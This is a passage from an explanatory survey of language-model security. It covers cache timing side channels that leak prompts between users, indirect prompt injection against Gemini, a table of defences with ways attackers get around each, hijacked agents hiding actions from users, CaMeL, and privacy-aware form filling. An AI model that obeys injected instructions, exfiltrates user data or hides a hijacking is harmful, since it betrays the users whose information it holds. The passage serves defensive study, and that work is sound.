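Providers can also check for such leaks before deploying a model. Küchler, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation*, built a tool that labels each user's input and traces the labels through every step of the computation. Of 1,680 public model files, 361 were proved free of leaks between users and 269 were found to leak, all because of shared quantization scales. The tool reached neither result for the other 1,050, and it does not check for leaks through timing. *Sensitivity Inflation from Cross-Record Precision Routing in Private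 Quantized Fine-Tuning* (2026), which is about training on private data, recommends a simpler test, which is to process each record alone and in a batch and compare the results. It treats any decision computed over the whole batch as a possible leak, including routing to capacity-limited experts.

### Leaks through shared caches

Users can affect one another even when their requests arrive minutes apart. Many services cache the computation for the start of a prompt, so a later prompt with the same opening gets a faster reply. If all customers share the cache, an attacker can send a guessed opening and time the reply. A fast reply suggests that somebody else recently sent the same opening.

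The strongest evidence of a leak between users in real services comes from *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025), which tested 17 commercial providers in September and October 2024. The team found caching at eight providers and caches shared between all customers at seven, including OpenAI, where the shared cache affected a model that turns text into vectors for search. At least five providers made changes after the team warned them. The attack can confirm a guess at a long prompt opening, but the team could not extract unknown prompts token by token because one extra cached token made too little difference to the timing.

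Timing is even harder to read on a busy server. In *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels*, Abu Bakar (2026) measured a live server running an eight-billion-parameter model. With only the server's normal traffic, a cached prompt came back faster than an uncached one 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure fell to 53% under moderate extra load and was 57% under the heaviest load. Attacks that work on a quiet test machine may therefore be much less reliable in practice, though Abu Bakar doesn't regard heavy traffic as a defence.

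*Governing the KV Cache* (2026) traces these leaks to caches that identify an entry by its text alone, and fixes them by tying each entry to the account that created it. Gu and colleagues expected separate caches to have little effect on performance, since strangers rarely send prompts with the same long opening. But the added delay can be larger than that. Abu Bakar cites SafeKV, a defence that isolates only the sensitive entries, which reduced the extra wait for a first token from 50.41% to 11.74% on a large Qwen model.

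## Defending Gemini against instructions hidden in data

Unlike the attacks on shared batches, which depend on how a provider runs its model, an indirect prompt injection needs only text that the model will read. Suppose a user asks an assistant with access to their email to summarise the latest messages. One message, from a stranger, contains an instruction to find the user's passport number and email it back. If the assistant obeys, the stranger gets the number, and the user may see only an ordinary summary. The attack is called indirect because the stranger never uses the assistant and only sends data that it will read.

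Models struggle with this because they receive instructions and data as one sequence of tokens. The developer's rules, the user's request and the stranger's email share a context window, the text a model can take into account at once. The technology news site TechSpot describes this design as treating all text equally, even when some of it is malicious. A developer can add labels marking where an email starts and ends, but the labels are tokens too, and they don't force the model to ignore a command that appears between them. The model also can't ignore every instruction in an email, because users sometimes want it to act on one, such as a colleague's request to move a meeting.

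### Testing Gemini with attacks that adapt

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind tests Gemini against these attacks. Yona, one of its many authors, contributed a defence based on the model's attention, which the paper covers in an appendix.

The paper is about assistants that can call functions, meaning the model writes a command, such as one to send an email, and other software carries it out. The attacker controls some of the data the assistant retrieves, but not the user's request or the developer's instructions. In the main test scenario, the assistant has access to private information and reads an email containing the attack. The attack succeeds if the model calls the function that sends the information to the attacker, but not if it only mentions the hidden instruction in its reply. The attack success rate is the share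 of attempts that succeed.

Writing such emails by hand is slow, so the team automated it. A program drafts a hidden instruction, tries it on Gemini, revises it based on the response, and tries again. Google DeepMind calls this automated red teaming and can repeat it on each new version of the model.

The team used these attacks to compare defences, some from earlier research and some of its own. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025), a shorter account of the work, lists six. Each has a plausible weakness that an attacker could look for:

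| Defence | How it works | How an attacker might get around it |
|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | The prompt includes examples of attacks and of the right response | Write an attack unlike the examples |
| Spotlighting | The system marks untrusted text so that the model can tell it apart | Find wording that the model obeys despite the marks |
| Paraphrasing | A model rewrites the data before the assistant reads it | Use an instruction whose meaning survives rewriting |
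| Perplexity filter | The system blocks text that a language model finds very improbable | Write the attack in fluent prose |
| Classifier | A separate model looks for signs of an attack | Keep revising until the classifier passes the text |
| Self-reflection | The model checks its own response for signs of manipulation | Persuade the model that the action is legitimate |

The perplexity filter shows why a defence can do well in one test and badly in another. Perplexity is e raised to the negative of the average logprob of a text's tokens. It is 10 if the model gives every token a probability of 1 in 10, and 10,000 if it gives every token a probability of 1 in 10,000. Some automated attacks produce strings of near-random tokens, which have very high perplexity, so a filter tested only on those would look excellent. But an attacker who knows about the filter can search for attacks that also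 have low perplexity.

The defences significantly reduced the success rate of basic attacks, which the team had not tailored to any particular defence. When the team did tailor its attacks, even defences that had done well, such as spotlighting and self-reflection, became much less effective. Google DeepMind concludes that a defence tested only on fixed attacks gives "a false sense of security". The comparison supports this well, because the model and the defence stayed the same and only the attacker's effort changed.

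### Training Gemini to ignore injected instructions

All six defences leave the model unchanged. For Gemini 2.5, the team also used adversarial training on the model, which Google calls model hardening. They used automated red teaming to generate a large set of realistic scenarios with effective injections aimed at sensitive information. They then fine-tuned Gemini on responses that carried out the user's original request, such as summarising an email, and ignored the injected one. If the model had instead been trained to refuse whenever it saw something suspicious, anyone could have disabled the assistant by sending the user a suspicious email.

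According to Google DeepMind, the training significantly lowered the attack success rate without significantly affecting performance on normal tasks. The team also tests Gemini with attacks that adapt to it, which makes this a stronger result than a drop on a fixed list of attacks. But the training data came from the company's own attack generator and concentrated on stealing information, so the result may not extend to injections that try to make the assistant delete files or give a misleading summary, or to attacks in a style the generator never produces. Google DeepMind accepts that no model is "completely immune" and says its goal is to make attacks harder and more expensive.

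The main objection to this approach is that lowering an attack's success rate does not guarantee that it will fail. As with extracting memorised text, the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once grows with every attempt. If each email independently has a 1% chance of success, that chance is 63% after 100 emails and 95% after 300. Sending the same email to a million users would succeed about 10,000 times. A 1% error rate may be acceptable for a summary but is very poor for a security barrier. Researchers have also kept breaking defences that looked strong when published. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports this for defences against both prompt injections and jailbreaks, which are attempts by users to get past a model's safety training.

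Google's answer is to combine several defences. In June 2025, Google listed five layers that it had added to Gemini around the hardened model:

- Classifiers look for injected instructions in the content Gemini retrieves.
- Extra security instructions remind the model to keep to the user's task.
- A filter removes suspicious links and formatting. Without it, an attacker could have the assistant display an image whose web address contains private data, and loading the image would deliver the data to the attacker's server.
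- Gemini asks the user to confirm certain actions.
- Notifications tell users when Google has stopped an attack.

Google argues that layered defences force attackers to use methods that are easier to detect or take more resources. If three layers each missed 10% of attacks and failed independently, only 0.1% would pass all three. That is a best case, because an adaptive attacker searches for messages that get past every layer at once. The link filter and the confirmation step are the most valuable additions, since they can stop the damage even when every other layer has missed the attack. But confirmation works only if people read what they are approving, and someone asked the same question many times a day may stop reading it.

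### Google's approach in 2026

Google still describes indirect prompt injection as unsolved. Gavish (2026), who works on the security of Google's generative AI, writes that it is "not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on". The April 2026 post, *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, describes a continuous cycle of finding attacks and updating defences for Gemini in products such as Gmail and Docs.

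Google collects new attacks from its own testers, automated red teaming, outside researchers it pays for reports, and public disclosures. Staff reproduce each attack and add it to a central catalogue. A system called Simula then generates variants, which Google uses to retrain its classifiers, improve its models' instructions, and harden Gemini. Retraining takes time, so Google can also block an urgent threat by changing a setting, for example to remove a pattern of text or to stop the assistant from using certain tools one after another.

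Google measures a defence by running simulated attacks on its products with the defence on and then off. It keeps validation examples separate from training examples. This is sound practice, but both sets are variants of attacks in the catalogue, so good results are weaker evidence that a defence would stop an attack nobody has found yet. Gavish reports that hardening has reduced the success rate of attacks but gives no figure, so readers cannot compare Gemini's progress with that of other models.

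Dziemian (2026) reports on a public contest in which 464 participants made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. The security company Gray Swan designed the contest with British and American government institutes and several AI companies. Participants had to hijack an agent and hide the hijacking from the user, and they succeeded against all 13 models. Because they made nearly 600 attempts each on average, the results are a poor measure of the risk from any one malicious email, but they are strong evidence that models in early 2026 still could not guarantee safety by themselves.

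### Keeping data away from the plan

Google DeepMind also developed a different approach, CaMeL ("capabilities for machine learning"), which limits what a model can do if it is fooled. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Yona is not one of the paper's ten authors, but his frequent co-authors Shumailov, Hayes and Carlini are.

Suppose a user writes, "Send my accountant the invoice number from Dana's latest email." One model sees only this request and writes a short program:

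1. Fetch Dana's latest email.
2. Extract the invoice number from it.
3. Look up the accountant's address in the user's contacts.
4. Send the number to that address.

A second model reads the email and extracts the number, but it has no access to tools. If the email also contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, the instruction has no effect, because the program has already been written and doesn't include that step. CaMeL thus keeps untrusted data out of the control flow, the sequence of actions that a program takes.

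The email can still affect the values the program handles. For example, hidden text might make the second model return a password from elsewhere in the email instead of the invoice number. CaMeL therefore labels every value with its source, and software checks these labels against security policies before each tool call. A policy might allow text from Dana's email to go to Dana or the user but require confirmation before it goes to anyone else. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), a separate paper on using the system in companies, contrasts this with an ordinary sandbox, which restricts which tools a program may use. A sandbox that permits email cannot distinguish a harmful email from one the user wanted, whereas CaMeL can check where the contents came from.

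The labels and policies don't verify that a value is true, so if Dana's email gives a false invoice number, the accountant will receive it. CaMeL's protection also depends on the policies, which developers have to write and maintain. TechSpot names this work as one of CaMeL's main drawbacks, along with frequent requests for confirmation that could frustrate users. The plan can also be a limitation, because the steps for some useful requests, such as "do whatever Dana asks in her email", depend on the untrusted text. CaMeL's programs are written in a restricted form of Python, and according to *Operationalizing CaMeL*, features inherited from Python make it hard to prove in advance where information can flow. The paper recommends a purpose-built language with simple conditions and limits on loops.

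Security specialists welcomed the design. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) called it the first design to break a trend of "alarmingly little progress" over two and a half years. Bruce Schneier, in *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security*, thought it looked like an important advance. Their enthusiasm seems justified for tasks that an assistant can plan in advance, because CaMeL can then rule out whole classes of attack, which training cannot do. Hardening remains useful for open-ended tasks and when the harm lies in what the assistant tells its user.

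### Sharing only what the situation calls for

An assistant can also give away private information when nobody is attacking it. A form for a clothing shop's newsletter might ask for a date of birth, and a helpful assistant that knows the date might fill it in. Ghalebikesabi, Bagdasaryan and colleagues (2024) studied how to prevent this in *Operationalizing Contextual Integrity in Privacy-Conscious Assistants*. Yona is the fourth author, and the paper credits him with contributing to the software and figures. The paper appeared in a journal as *Privacy Awareness for Information-Sharing Assistants* (2025).

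The study builds on contextual integrity, a theory by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. Under this theory, whether sharing information is appropriate depends on who sends it, who receives it, whom it concerns and what it is for. A patient's medical history may properly go to a doctor but not to an employer.

The team invented personas with 51 kinds of personal information and generated 126 forms from 14 scenarios, such as opening a bank account or registering for a work event. Eight people judged which information each scenario required. The team counted an item as necessary only if none of the eight disagreed, except where a law settled the question. It then measured the assistant's utility, which is the share of necessary fields it filled in correctly, and its leakage, which is the share of unnecessary fields it filled in.

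The simplest assistant was a single model told to leave inappropriate fields blank. The others used a separate supervisor to decide which fields the form-filling model would see at all. One supervisor gave only a decision, another was asked to explain its reasons, and a third first wrote an "information flow card" listing the details that matter under contextual integrity. The table compares three of these designs, with leakage first and utility second:

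| Model | Single model | Supervisor, decision only | Supervisor with card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | 21% / 79% | 3% / 82% | 1% / 86% |
| Gemini Pro | 46% / 71% | 1% / 66% | 4% / 72% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% / 90% | 0% / 66% | 0% / 66% |
| Mistral Small | 77% / 72% | 38% / 84% | 6% / 81% |

Most of the improvement came from separating the decision to share from the task of filling in the form. The card helped Mistral Small a great deal. Compared with the plain supervisor, however, it reduced leakage on Gemini Ultra by only two percentage points and slightly increased it on Gemini Pro. Reducing leakage can also make a model worse at the task. Gemma leaked nothing under supervision but failed to fill in about a third of the necessary fields correctly.

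The test conditions were simpler than real use. The personas all lived in the United States, and their information came as a labelled list, whereas a real assistant would have to search through years of email. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues left malicious forms to future work. The supervisor reads the form's description, so a dishonest website could try to mislead it by claiming that a shoe order requires a social security number.

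Later evidence is mixed on whether prompts are enough. Schneier, in *LLMs and Contextual Integrity*, quotes a study in which models leaked different details when researchers ran the same prompt five times. Prompts about privacy made the models share everything or nothing. Training may work better. Lan et al. (2025), in *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, used only about 700 synthetic examples to teach models to reason about what information is appropriate to share in a given situation. Inappropriate disclosures fell substantially while the models still did their tasks, and the improvement also appeared in a separate test of assistants' actions with human-labelled examples.
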